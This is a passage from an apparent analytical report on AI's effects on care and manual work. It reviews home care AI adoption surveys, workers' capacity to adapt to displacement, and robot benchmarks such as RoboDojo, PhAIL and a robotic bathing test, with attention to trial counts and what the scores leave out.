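The advice may also become less useful as more people follow it. According to Axios, about 11 million people work in the 40 occupations Microsoft rated most vulnerable, and about 5.5 million work in the 40 it rated least vulnerable. If a tenth of the first group moved into the second, the second would grow by a fifth, which would probably hold down wages. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, give the example of displaced clerks moving into childcare. AI can do little of that work, but the newcomers could still make childcare workers more vulnerable.

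A job that is safe from AI can still be a bad job. The National Council on Aging's *A New Era of Care* (2026), a series of reports funded by the US Administration for Community Living, considers home care workers at very low risk of automation, though it calls for more research. It also reports that 36% of them live in or near poverty. The Council expects 6.1 million job openings in home care between 2024 and 2034, in a workforce of 3.2 million. If that workforce grew by 17%, the rate projected for aides, it would gain about 540,000 jobs, so more than nine-tenths of the openings would be to replace workers who leave.

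### How AI is entering direct care

Most home care agencies that use AI seem to use it for office work. HHAeXchange, which sells software to these agencies, surveyed 465 of them in the US for its *2026 Homecare Insights* (2026). The report describes 57.1% as engaging with AI, but that includes 31% that were only considering it, 12.8% that had tried it and 13.3% that were actively using it. The most common use was writing notes and other documentation (22.4%, which presumably includes trials). Agencies most often asked for help with filling shifts and scheduling (37.8%).

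A survey of UK home care agencies by Birdie, another software company, found that 70% use AI. Differences in the questions could explain much of the gap, since 63% of the UK users use ChatGPT, and a manager who uses it to tidy up an email might count as a user. A third of the agencies that use AI have no written rules for it.

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,085 care providers in England about technology in general. The survey found that 63% used digital rostering and 43% used monitoring equipment with sensors, but it didn't measure how many of these systems contain AI. When asked what would help them adopt more technology, 44% of providers wanted assurance that it is safe.

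They have little evidence to go on. The second report in the National Council on Aging's series looks for uses of AI across 40 responsibilities of home care workers and agencies, and it found very few rigorous, independent evaluations. These are some of its examples:

| Use | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Honor, which matches workers with clients | The company's own claims about retention and satisfaction |
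| Detecting falls | Kami Vision's camera | The company's claim of 99.5% accuracy |
| Monitoring daily activity | CarePredict's wearable device | A peer-reviewed study in assisted living |
| Detecting a lost pulse | Google's Pixel Watch 3 | Clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration |
| Documentation | Microsoft's Dragon Copilot | Early results from clinical settings, not home care |
| Companionship | Replika and similar chatbots | A randomised trial of a "friend" chatbot |

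Only the pulse alarm clearly passed an outside check before US customers could use it. That check concerned the device, so it doesn't show whether home care clients are better off with one.

The CarePredict study followed 490 residents of six assisted living communities over 24 months. Communities with the system had 40% fewer hospitalisations and 69% fewer falls. But communities that buy such a system may also be better staffed, which could help explain the difference. Residents in assisted living also have staff nearby to respond to a warning, whereas a client at home may be alone until the next visit.

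An accuracy figure like Kami Vision's is hard to interpret without knowing what it measures. If it is the share of one-minute clips the camera labels correctly, 99.5% would mean about seven mistakes a day. A camera that never raised an alarm would score even higher, because almost every minute passes without a fall. A buyer needs to know what share of real falls the camera detects and how many false alarms it raises each week.

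Researchers have tested some monitoring more rigorously. *The Invisible Human-in-the-Loop* (Sucharitrak, 2026), a review of AI in nursing assistants' work, includes a Canadian randomised trial of sensors in older clients' homes. Sucharitrak, who also works as a nursing assistant, describes remote monitoring's results as mixed and often limited. The review found better documentation and more surveillance of staff, but the effect on quality of care is unknown. Managers and vendors usually choose the tools without consulting the assistants, and in one Swedish survey only 52.1% of assistant nurses had any training in care technology.

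Using AI even for documentation carries risk, because mistakes in care records can cause harm later. In home care, for example, an aide who has never met the client may rely entirely on the previous visitor's notes. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research body, found that AI note-taking saved social workers time but created a "great risk" of inaccurate records, according to Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026).

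Birdie reports more encouraging figures. Among agencies that England's care regulator reinspected after they adopted AI, 59% received a better rating and none received a worse one. But without similar figures for agencies that don't use AI, nobody can tell whether AI contributed to the improvement.

For companionship, the Council cites a 2025 trial in which anxiety fell by 30% to 35% with a chatbot and by 45% to 50% with therapy. Because both groups received treatment, the trial doesn't show how much anxiety would have fallen without it. It also doesn't establish that other chatbots are safe for isolated or confused clients.

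Families are adopting AI without any agency to check it. Monin, Angrisani and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and predictors of artificial intelligence chatbots use for caregiving*, surveyed 1,300 unpaid carers in the US in 2025. Of these, 487 had used a chatbot, and a quarter of those users (about 9% of all the carers) had used one for caregiving. A third of those who had used one for caregiving wanted emotional support. Chatbot users were more likely to use one for caregiving if they felt uncertain in their role or had lower scores for internet skills and cognitive ability. These carers may therefore be less likely to notice bad advice. A test built from clinicians' questions, such as HealthBench Professional, doesn't measure how well a chatbot serves them.

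### Which workers could cope with losing their jobs

Exposure measures don't show how workers would fare if they lost their jobs, so Manning and Aguirre built an index of adaptive capacity for 356 occupations, which cover 95.9% of the US workforce. It has four components:

- savings and other liquid wealth, minus unsecured debts
- how similar the occupation's skills are to those of other occupations, with extra weight for growing ones
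- how many jobs there are per square mile where its workers live
- the share of its workers aged 55 or over, which counts against it

Manning and Aguirre convert each component to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average. They then average the four z-scores and convert the result to a percentile. An occupation with scores of −1.0 for savings, −0.2 for skills, −0.3 for local jobs and −0.5 for age (already reversed) would average −0.5. Because the components have equal weight, plentiful local jobs can offset a lack of savings, even though a worker with no savings may not have time to look for those jobs.

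The evidence also differs between components. In one US study that Manning and Aguirre cite, workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely than those aged 35 to 44 to find work again. Savings make unemployment easier to bear, but there is little evidence that they lead to better-paid jobs.

Workers who are highly exposed to AI are often well placed to adapt. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million have above-average adaptive capacity, but 6.1 million are in the lowest quarter. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that 86% of these 6.1 million are women.

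| Occupation | Workers | Exposure to language models | Adaptive capacity (percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 2.5 million | 50% | 22 |
| Secretaries, except legal, medical and executive | 1.7 million | 59% | 14 |
| Medical secretaries | 831,000 | 62% | 23 |
| Insurance sales agents | 469,000 | 53% | 24 |
| Court, municipal and licence clerks | 170,000 | 58% | 11 |
| Web and digital interface designers | 111,000 | 68% | 100 |

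The three largest occupations in the table make up more than four-fifths of the vulnerable group. Raising the cut-off from the 25th percentile to the 30th would add about 1.3 million people to the group, most of them receptionists. Vulnerable workers' share of employment is highest in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie in Wyoming and Springfield in Illinois, where universities and governments employ many clerks.

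The index has two important limitations. First, it relies on studies of workers who lost their jobs while related occupations remained stable. If AI reduced most kinds of clerical work at once, a payroll clerk's skills would transfer mainly to other jobs that were also disappearing. Second, the exposure measure covers only language models, so the 6.1 million can't include truck drivers who might lose work to self-driving vehicles. Combining adaptive capacity with a measure of robot exposure would help to cover such workers.

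Benchmarks also give little warning for vulnerable clerical workers. Clerical work is mostly digital and can be tested without a robot, yet fewer than half of office and administrative occupations count as covered on Mercor's map. Benchmarks contain many office tasks, but together these don't test a whole clerical job, which includes dealing with phone calls, visitors and missing forms. A labour ministry could start with tests for general office clerks, secretaries and medical secretaries, and combine the results with local hiring data to decide where to offer help first.

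### Questions to ask about a benchmark claim

An official or employer who reads that AI performs as well as nurses, clerks or care workers should ask four questions:

1. Whose tasks are in the test? A nurse's care plan is a small part of a nurse's work, and an aide's work may not be there at all.
2. In what setting did the system do them? Results from a hospital or assisted living may not hold in a private home with poor internet and nobody else present.
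3. What did the testers exclude? Look for physical work, conversations, missing information and cases that were hard to grade.
4. What would a wrong answer cost, and who would pay? If a missed fall would injure a client, the buyer should ask for the number of missed falls in a trial with similar clients, and for a plan for when the alarm fails.

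## Testing manual work

Robotics researchers have many tests of manual tasks, and a robot's score depends on the testers' choices about simulation, hardware, tasks, the number of trials and what to measure. Results can therefore all be correct even when they seem to contradict one another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a best success rate of 89.4% on RLBench, a set of short tasks for a simulated robot arm, and 12.4% on BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of simulated household activities. On RoboDojo, a benchmark from July 2026 that includes real robots, the best AI model succeeded in 12.8% of the real trials. Some warehouses already use robots that pick items with more than 99% reliability.

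### Simulation or real hardware

Simulated tests take much less time and labor than physical ones. A computer can run many copies of a scene at once and reset them instantly, whereas a person has to put real objects back in place after every trial. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested most of its 30 models 6,300 times each in simulation, and tested ten models on real robots, 180 times each.

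The usual worry is that simulation overstates how well robots perform. Simulators only approximate friction and contact, and their cameras and motors are less noisy than real ones. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* adds that a model trained and tested in the same simulator may have memorised the setup. RoboDojo partly supports this. When the team changed the lighting, background, clutter and objects, the score of the best model in simulation fell from 22.0 to 1.6 out of 100, even with partial credit.

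Simulation can also understate real-world performance. Expert operators using remote control completed 76% of RoboDojo's simulated trials and 100% of its real ones. Of the ten models tested both ways, InternVLA-A1 came eighth in simulation and second on real robots. The simulated and real tasks are different, which may partly explain these gaps, but choosing a model by its simulated ranking is still risky.

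*ManipulationNet* (Chen, Kimble and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-way trade-off between realism, access and verification. Simulations are open to everyone and easy to verify, but they aren't realistic. Competitions are realistic and verifiable, but many teams can't afford to attend. Standard sets of objects let any laboratory run a realistic test, but nobody checks whether it followed the rules. The team's project, also called ManipulationNet, sends identical kits of objects to laboratories, collects their attempts through its own software, and has a central committee grade them.

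### Which robot does the task

RoboDojo uses three two-armed robots, each with its own six tasks. The best model, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 21.7% of trials on a robot called Piper and 3.3% on another called Piper X. The results can't separate the effect of the robot from the effect of its tasks, which included stacking bowls for Piper and putting the cap on a pen for Piper X.

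A more useful comparison is with a person operating the same robot by remote control. If the operator fails too, the hardware may be the problem. RoboDojo's operators succeeded every time, so its robots can physically do all 18 real tasks, and the models' failures come from poor control.

That comparison is limited to tasks that the benchmark's robots can physically do, because the models learn each task from 100 demonstrations that people recorded by operating the robot. Two arms fixed beside a table can't climb a ladder or crawl under a sink, so the benchmark could not have included roofing or plumbing, however good the models were.

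### How BEHAVIOR-1K chose its tasks

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed *BEHAVIOR-1K* as a benchmark based on what people need. They collected about 2,000 activities from time-use surveys and from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. They then asked 1,461 people in the US to rate, on a ten-point scale, how much they would like a robot to do these activities, and collected 50 ratings for each. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor scored highest, and playing games scored lowest. The benchmark consists of the 909 activities with the highest scores and 91 from an earlier version.

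Members of the public then defined each activity in a simple formal language. A definition lists the objects, their starting condition and the goal. The goal of cooking dinner might be that the food is cooked and on a plate. The simulator tracks temperature, wetness and dirt, and checks at the end whether the goal has been met, so the robot can use any method. The activities take place in 50 simulated places, including houses, restaurants, offices and gardens.

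This is a good way to choose chores for a home robot but a weaker way to judge how much work robots could do. The ratings show which chores people would like to give up, but not how many hours anyone spends on them or what employers pay for. A hotel cleaner also has to finish a room on time, which a definition based only on the final state of the objects doesn't include.

The difference in tasks probably explains much of the large gap between RLBench and BEHAVIOR-1K scores. Realism can't explain it, because both benchmarks are simulations. Each of the 18 RLBench tasks in the AI Index is a short manipulation, such as stacking items, and the system gets 100 demonstrations of it. In BEHAVIOR-1K, the robot has to move around a home and finish a long series of steps. If each step had an 89.4% chance of success and the steps were independent, a chain of 19 would succeed about 12% of the time. Real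 steps aren't independent, since a robot can sometimes retry and a badly placed pan can make later steps fail, but the calculation shows how small chances of failure add up over a long task.

The 12.4% is the full-task success rate of the winning team in a 2025 competition. The same team met about 26% of the goals within the tasks, a measure that gives credit for partly completed tasks.

RoboDojo's 12.8% also depends on the mix of tasks. The model succeeded in 23 of 180 trials, and 11 of those successes came from two tasks, stacking bowls and standing bottles upright. Without those two tasks, the rate would have been 7.5%. The model never succeeded at seven of the 18 tasks, and none of the ten models earned even partial credit for plugging in a charger.

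The score is also a snapshot of published models from 3 July 2026. To get a verified place on the leaderboard, developers have to release the model and its code, which excludes companies that keep their best systems private.

### How many trials to run

If a robot succeeds in nine of ten trials, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%, according to the Wilson interval, a standard method. RoboDojo runs ten trials per task on real robots, which is normal for the field. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, reviewed 13 papers on robot models and found that most ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and none reported a confidence interval.

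For a success rate p and a margin of error m, the number of trials needed is roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m².

With a success rate of 90% (p = 0.9) and a margin of error of two percentage points (m = 0.02), the formula gives 864 trials. NVIDIA uses a more cautious method. When 90% of 70 trials succeed, that method gives a range of 80.5% to 95.9%, and it takes 1,030 trials to get within about two points.

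The table uses the invented figures from the earlier comparison of grading methods. Each trial takes 20 minutes at $60 an hour, so it costs $20.

| Question | Trials | Staff cost |
|---|---|---|
| What is the success rate, to within 5 points, if it is near 50%? | 384 | $7,680 |
| What is the success rate, to within 2 points, if it is near 90%? | 864 | $17,280 |
| Is one robot 5 points better than another? | 600 to 1,500 for each robot | $24,000 to $60,000 |

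These costs are for a single task. Running 864 trials of each of RoboDojo's 18 real tasks would cost about $311,000 per model, compared with $3,600 for the 180 trials the team ran. Language benchmarks avoid part of this cost because they have no scene to reset, as *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out.

Testers can save money if they only need to know whether two models differ. Arkhangelskiy records how long each model takes to move every item, then finds the largest gap between the two models' completion curves. This uses more information than counting how many items a model moves before a deadline. The method reliably distinguished two of three closely matched pairs with 25 to 30 trials per object. But it doesn't establish how often either model fails, which is what a buyer needs to know.

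Tournaments can also reduce the number of trials needed. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends them because each model needs to be compared with only some of the others. In RoboArena, volunteers compare pairs of models on real robots. But some teams that had signed up as judges often left assigned comparisons unfinished, which could distort the ranking if they skipped the ones they didn't like.

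More trials can't make up for a narrow range of objects. A thousand attempts with the same towel would give a precise success rate for that towel but very little information about a fitted sheet.

### Measuring speed and interruptions

PhAIL, a benchmark from the company Positronic Robotics, measures how much a robot gets done in an hour and how often somebody has to intervene, both of which a factory manager wants to know. A robot arm has to move wooden spoons, towels, scissors or batteries one at a time from one container to another. The operator who loads the first container doesn't know which model is controlling the arm. The results below come from the company's *Introducing PhAIL*.

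| Who or what does the work | Items per hour | Share of items moved | Time between failures or assists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person using their hands | 1,331 | 100% | Not given |
| Person operating the robot | 330 | 100% | Not given |
| π0.5 | 64 | 48.5% | 4.0 minutes |
| GR00T N1.6 | 60 | 47.7% | 3.9 minutes |
| ACT | 44 | 35.0% | 3.6 minutes |
| SmolVLA | 18 | 10.8% | 2.7 minutes |

The best model moves almost half the items, but at only about a twentieth of a person's speed. A person operating the robot is four times slower than one working by hand, and the model is about five times slower than the person operating the robot. A better model therefore wouldn't match human hands unless it used the arm far better than a skilled operator can.

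The interruptions are at least as serious. A robot that needs help every four minutes needs it 15 times an hour. If each interruption took a minute, the helper could have moved about 330 items by hand in those 15 minutes, five times what the robot moves in an hour. The robot would save labour only if each interruption took less than about 12 seconds.

Which model ranks first can depend on the measure. GR00T moves the largest share of items within 30 seconds. π0.5 is slightly ahead on average time relative to a human operator, at 13.8% with failures counted as very slow attempts, though its lead over GR00T is well within the margin of error. ACT has the highest chance of beating a human operator to a single item. ACT is often quick when it succeeds but loses more time overall, so the best choice depends on whether the buyer minds slow attempts more than occasional very bad ones.

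A plain success rate can also hide mistakes. In an example from NVIDIA, a robot puts every plastic bottle in a bin, as instructed, but also adds an orange. Whether that counts as a success depends on how carefully someone wrote the scoring rule.

PhAIL covers only one task, one kind of arm and four objects that the models had already seen in training. The company used each model's standard training recipe, so an expert could probably get better results from the models. Small changes in the setup also affect the results. GR00T's completion rate fell by 22 percentage points when the camera was on the opposite side from the container of items.

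Positronic Robotics also reports that models did better on objects with more training data, with a correlation of 0.96. But the correlation is based on only four objects, and wooden spoons, which had the most data, may be easier to pick up than batteries. Toloka, a data company that Robotics & Automation News lists among the project's partners, would benefit if buyers concluded that robots need more data.

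### Reviewing robots task by task

Benchmarks mostly test models that researchers can download. To find out what the best robots could do, Rivière and Denain reviewed company demonstrations, research papers and commercial deployments in February 2026. They considered only robots that act without human control and placed 14 tasks in five stages:

| Stage | Industry | Home | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
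| Early research | Assemble IKEA furniture | Cook simple meals | |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connect cables inside a computer; insert small objects | Water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash | |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Fold laundry; tidy a bedroom | |
| Pilot deployment | | | Carry a person through a building; deliver food |
| Production deployment | Pick and place varied items | | Inspect things underwater |

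Navigation is ahead mainly because it tolerates larger errors. A robot that is ten centimetres out of position can still cross a room but can't pick up a glass. Robots handle objects best where people have arranged the surroundings for them. Amazon's Vulcan, for example, picks items in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle one.

Warehouse picking therefore gets the highest rating in this review, even though the best model on PhAIL leaves half the items unpicked. Vulcan is a purpose-built machine in a workplace designed around it, while PhAIL mostly tests general-purpose models that learned the task from about 13 hours of demonstrations. PhAIL's results are good evidence about those models, but they don't reliably show whether a warehouse can automate picking.

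A task's rating depends heavily on how the task is defined, as with laundry. Robots from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and the clients accepted 99% of them. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. A task defined as "fold towels" would probably be rated as production deployment, but ordinary laundry is still rated as being at the laboratory stage.

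Rivière and Denain see transfer, the ability to handle new objects and places without retraining, as the main bottleneck. They consider speed less important. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but one that works 20 hours a day makes up part of the difference, and few people would mind if their laundry took all afternoon. Many of the success rates in their review come from the robot companies themselves, which choose what to film.

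Demonstrations can still reveal early progress that benchmarks miss. The roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges in September 2025 and expected the hardest to take a year or more. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, including spreading peanut butter and washing windows. Holson now thinks useful home robots are at least six years away, down from at least 15. But Rivière and Denain put the average success rate on these challenges at around 52%, and Holson warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail. A single success is enough to show someone tracking the limits of robots that a task is within reach, but a hotel deciding whether to buy a robot needs to know the success rate.

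### Reducing manual work to 18 elementary tasks

Testing every manual job separately would be extremely expensive. In *Hand dexterity remains a barrier to automation*, Ryu, Ahn and Cho propose testing combinations of a few elementary tasks instead. They run RLWRLD, which develops robots with dexterous hands. They say that thousands of tasks they observed in real workplaces break down into 18 elementary ones. Their benchmark, DexBench, combines these into about 80 cases that they say cover most of the manipulation in manufacturing, logistics and services.

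DexBench rates each task by how hard the object is to perceive and control, from a rigid box to a piece of cloth, and by the kind of skill involved. The skill scale has five levels, which include finding a secure grip, acting at the right moment and recovering from a failed first try. Lifting a box needs one of these skills, while folding clothes needs all five. Ryu and colleagues conclude that a robot's result would show "how much real work it can actually do."

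Even a short list of elementary tasks takes thousands of trials to test to the standard that a whole job requires. Suppose a job has 12 independent steps, each of which is one of the elementary tasks. A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time finishes the job 54% of the time, and one that succeeds 99% of the time finishes it 89% of the time. Showing that a robot reaches 99% on one elementary task takes about 300 flawless trials, so testing all 18 tasks would take about 5,400, and testing all 80 cases would take about 24,000.

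The steps of a job also depend on one another. A robot that can load a dishwasher and wipe a counter still has to notice that the counter is dirty, find somewhere to put the dishes and avoid dripping on the part it has just cleaned. Rivière and Denain found robots that were close to reliable at each of those two subtasks, but none that had cleaned a whole kitchen. In NVIDIA's simulated tests, no model could complete more than four complex subtasks in a row.

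RoboDojo includes eight simulated tasks that combine familiar skills in unfamiliar ways. For example, a model may have learned to grasp objects but never had to pick up a particular one on request. The best model succeeded 1.7% of the time, compared with about 80% for human operators. The models were also unreliable at the tasks they had trained on. Because they hadn't mastered the individual skills, their low scores on the combined tasks aren't strong evidence against DexBench's approach.

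A better test would try a dozen different robots on both the elementary tasks and one complete job, such as cleaning hotel rooms. If the elementary scores predicted how many rooms each robot cleaned properly, buyers could rely on those scores for similar work. But if one robot cleaned three times as many rooms as another with the same scores, the list of elementary tasks would be missing something important.

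DexBench could be useful even without that evidence, because failure is easier to interpret than success. A robot that can't seat an electrical connector can't do a job that requires that step, unless the employer redesigns the job. A factory could use the 18 tasks to rule out unsuitable robots cheaply and then try the remaining robots on its own production line.

### Manual occupations without a test

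The tests described here come closest to the work of warehouse pickers, packers, cleaners, laundry workers, kitchen staff and some factory assemblers, though they match even these jobs only partly. BEHAVIOR-1K has around 200 cleaning activities and more than 200 cooking activities, but they are simulated, and PhAIL tests only one of the movements a picker makes during a shift.

These benchmarks include almost no construction or repair work, which employs about 12 million people in the United States. None of them takes its tasks from roofers, plumbers, electricians, bricklayers, car mechanics or lift engineers, although a few of BEHAVIOR-1K's household chores may overlap with simple repairs. None of the 14 tasks that Rivière and Denain rated comes from a building site, even though they mention robots that lay bricks or survey land. They chose tasks partly because there was enough evidence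 to assess them, which leaves out work that no robot company has tried to demonstrate. DexBench wouldn't fill the gap either, since it draws on manufacturing, logistics and services. Farm work such as pruning vines or milking cows is also missing from these tests.

These occupations are hard to test because the work takes place in attics, ditches and engine bays, it often destroys materials, and much of the skill is in finding out what is wrong. A plumber who arrives at a house with a damp ceiling doesn't yet know which pipe to fix, whereas nearly every robot benchmark begins with an instruction that names the task.

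Trade schools have already solved part of this problem. Apprentices practise on mock walls, short sections of roof and engines with deliberate faults, and an instructor decides whether the work is good enough. A robot could take the same practical exam. Testers would get realistic tasks, experienced graders and a group of human beginners for comparison. They could also hide the fault so that the robot has to find it before starting the repair.

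## Testing care work

Examiners can check a plumber's work immediately by turning on the tap, but the effects of care may not appear for weeks. Helping a frail person bathe is a good example of care work because it combines physical skill with most other parts of care.

### What a good bath involves

An aide bathing someone has to rub hard enough to clean the skin without bruising it, and keep the person from slipping. In *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*, Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues (2026) recorded clinicians who wore gloves with 65 pressure sensors each as they washed volunteers. In one recording, the clinician steadies the volunteer's left shoulder with one hand and washes the back with the other.

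The rest of the work requires little force. People who need help with washing often feel shame and helplessness, according to *A robotic shower system*. The aide therefore has to ask before touching, keep the person covered and warm, and talk in a way that puts them at ease. An aide who comes every week may also notice a new bruise, and a client who trusts the aide may explain how it got there.

| Part of the bath | What a tester could measure | Does an ordinary success rate record it? |
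|---|---|---|
| Washing the right places | Area of skin cleaned | Yes, if the test defines "clean" |
| Force on the skin | Peak force, redness, bruises | No |
| Balance | Slips and grabs for support | Only if a fall ends the trial |
| Consent | Whether the carer asks, and stops after a refusal | No, and stopping may count as failure |
| Privacy and warmth | Minutes uncovered, complaints of cold | No |
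| Conversation | Signs of distress or ease | No |
| Noticing a new bruise | Share of new marks reported | No |
| Trust | Refusals and requests over several weeks | No |

Ordinary human care can be a low standard to compare a robot with. Nguyen, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Not as simple as it seems*, observed 50 bed baths and 50 showers in eight Californian nursing homes. Staff failed to clean residents properly 88% to 100% of the time, depending on the body part, and 86 of the 100 residents complained of being cold. Staff knew someone was watching, so their usual practice may have been worse. All eight homes were in one county, though, and homes elsewhere may do better.

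A robot could beat these figures and still give a poor bath, so testers should also compare it with a written standard of good bathing. They should consider improvements that are cheaper than a robot, too. Staff got 80% of the procedural steps wrong when residents were cold and 47% when they weren't, which suggests that more hot water would help.

### A benchmark for robotic bathing

The most detailed test of robotic bathing so far is *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, September 2026). In it, a simulated robot touches, pushes and scrubs a simulated person lying on a nursing bed. Earlier benchmarks often treated the person as a rigid object or replayed recorded human movements, so the body didn't respond to the robot's touch.

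In this simulation, the person has a rigid skeleton with soft layers over areas such as the forearm, upper arm and abdomen. Pressing on a soft layer dents it and passes force to the bone underneath, which may move the limb. The connection between flesh and bone works like a spring with a shock absorber:

force = stiffness × displacement + damping × speed of displacement.

To make the simulated flesh realistic, the team had a real robot arm push the forearm and abdomen of a medical manikin and recorded the force at each depth. They repeated the pushes in simulation and calibrated the soft layers to match the measured forces. The upper arm uses the forearm's settings because the team didn't measure it separately. Manikins aren't made of human tissue, so the match doesn't show that the simulation is accurate for an 85-year-old's skin.

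The seven tasks are touching the forearm, upper arm and abdomen, scrubbing the same three areas, and pushing the forearm. Each method gets 20 attempts at each task, or 140 in total. It receives camera images, depth information and an instruction such as "gently scrub the abdomen". Only the scoring software has access to the simulated forces and joint angles, so a method can't rely on information it would lack in a real bathroom.

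Published estimates put the force at which pain begins at 100 newtons on the arm and 60 on the abdomen. He and colleagues set the safety limit at 35% of these values, or 35 and 21 newtons, roughly the weight of 3.6 and 2.1 kilograms.

The study compared three ways of controlling the robot. The "state machine" takes one picture at the start, a script works out possible movements from it, and a language model picks among them. VoxPoser uses language and vision models to build a three-dimensional map of where the robot should move. The third is π0.5, which had the best results of any model in RoboDojo's real trials but had not been trained on bathing.

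| Method | Touched the right area | Completed the task | Completed it in the right place within the force limit | Median peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State machine | 133 of 140 | 102 (72.9%) | 79 (56.4%) | 19.5 newtons |
| VoxPoser | 121 of 140 | 39 (27.9%) | 39 (27.9%) | 1.5 newtons |
| π0.5 | 0 of 140 | 1 (0.7%) | 0 | 15.4 newtons, all in the wrong place |

The state machine pressed too hard in 23 of its 102 successful attempts. VoxPoser was gentle and usually reached the right area, but in 68 of its 101 failures it made too little progress, for example by scrubbing too weakly. A buyer would therefore choose the state machine if they looked only at completion and VoxPoser if they looked only at force. The one success recorded for π0.5 was an error, because the robot had touched the wrong part of the body.

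The benchmark also scores how steadily the robot applies force, how continuously it moves, and how close it pushes the person's joints to their limits. The state machine's force varied much more during an attempt than VoxPoser's, which could matter to someone who is already nervous. He et al. didn't measure how any of this would feel to a person.

The drop from 72.9% to 56.4% depends heavily on the 35% limit. The state machine's safe success rate would be 35.0% with a limit of 20%, and 72.1% with the full pain threshold. Only one of the 102 successes would fail at the full threshold, so the result doesn't show that the robot would have hurt a healthy adult. A stricter limit makes sense for frail people, whose skin can bruise or tear more easily, but He and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't calibrate the 35% precisely. The methods ranked in the same order at every limit tested.

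π0.5's poor result is weak evidence about what it could learn, since it wasn't trained on the tasks. The benchmark also covers only a small part of bathing. None of the tasks measures whether the skin is clean, and the simulated person can't slip, feel cold or ask the robot to stop.

### Measuring robots in aged care homes

A robot that passes a simulated test still has to work among walkers, visitors and tired staff. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, propose testing in four stages: simulation, laboratory trials, pilot studies lasting weeks or months, and long-term use. They want testers to keep the same core measures throughout:

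- near misses and other safety events
- false alarms per resident per day
- changes in caregivers' workload
- time to recover after a failure
- how often people mute, pause or opt out of the system
- minutes of use per day and participation over several weeks

Counting false alarms per resident shows how quickly they add up. At half a false alarm per resident per day, a home with 60 residents has 30 a day. If each takes four minutes to check, staff lose two hours a day, and they may start to ignore real alarms.

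Recovery time matters most in private homes. A nurse in a care home can restart a stuck robot, but a client who lives alone may have to wait for a relative or technician. A robot that breaks down once every ten days and takes three days to repair is out of use 30% of the time, however well it performs when it works.

Refusals are hard to interpret. A resident who often pauses a robot may dislike it or may feel comfortable controlling it, while one who never pauses it may be content or may not know how. Testers need to ask residents why they stopped the robot and check that everyone can find the control. Families may also want more monitoring than the resident does, so a relative's satisfaction is a poor substitute for the resident's.

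Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues don't say what score would be good enough on these measures, and they consider comparing results from different homes an open problem. They also warn that people often use a new robot less after the first few weeks, so a short trial can make it look more useful than it is.

Few studies would meet this standard. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) reviews robots that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Most of these robots talk with people, and few give physical help. Many of the studies lasted a single session, and many did not compare the robot with a human carer, usual care or a simpler robot.

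The participants often weren't the people who would need the robot. For example, adults without disabilities tested a feeding robot, and young adults tested a system for physical care. Some projects on dementia used invented patients or excluded people with dementia from the evaluation.

Participants often liked the robots. In one geriatric day-care unit, a robot's usability score rose from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100 after the team improved it and added a language model. But Qiu and colleagues found little evidence of better health, more independence or less work for carers. Few studies reported failures or near misses. In one that did, the robot gave a default reply to 47% of the requests it logged because it couldn't interpret them with enough confidence. This doesn't show that the robot was worse than others whose developers published no such figure.

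### Testing care that takes place through language

Some care consists mostly of talking, so researchers can test a language model on it without a robot. They can score the model's answers to factual questions, ask experts to rate its advice, or measure what happens to the people who receive that advice.

| Kind of care | Common or convenient test | Outcome that matters to the person |
|---|---|---|
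| Nursing | Licensing exam questions | Less pain, fewer falls and pressure sores |
| Childcare | Expert ratings of advice | A baby who feeds, sleeps and settles |
| Teaching support | Ratings of an explanation | What the pupil can do alone a month later |
| Emotional support | Ratings just after a reply | Mood and relationships months later |

Nursing exams are a convenient source of questions. *From knowledge to judgment* (Zhan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 9,800 questions from the Chinese nurse licensing exam. ChatGPT had scored between 49% and 59% on exams from 2017 to 2021, whereas four Chinese models scored above 90% on text questions in *Evaluating the performance of DeepSeek-V3, Doubao, ERNIE 4.5 Turbo and iFLYTEK Spark*. For *NurseLLM* (2025), registered nurses wrote 1,726 questions in the style of the US licensing exam.

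High scores on licensing questions show that models know a lot about nursing. But these questions, like GDPval's tasks, supply all the necessary information. They also allow only one reply, whereas clinicians gather information gradually, as *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) points out.

Research on AI in nursing mostly tests accuracy. *An Evaluation Framework for Large Language Models in Clinical Nursing* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 evaluations, 29 of which measured accuracy. Only two focused mainly on communicating with patients or educating them, and few used real clinical data or took place during normal nursing work. The review only covers studies up to June 2025.

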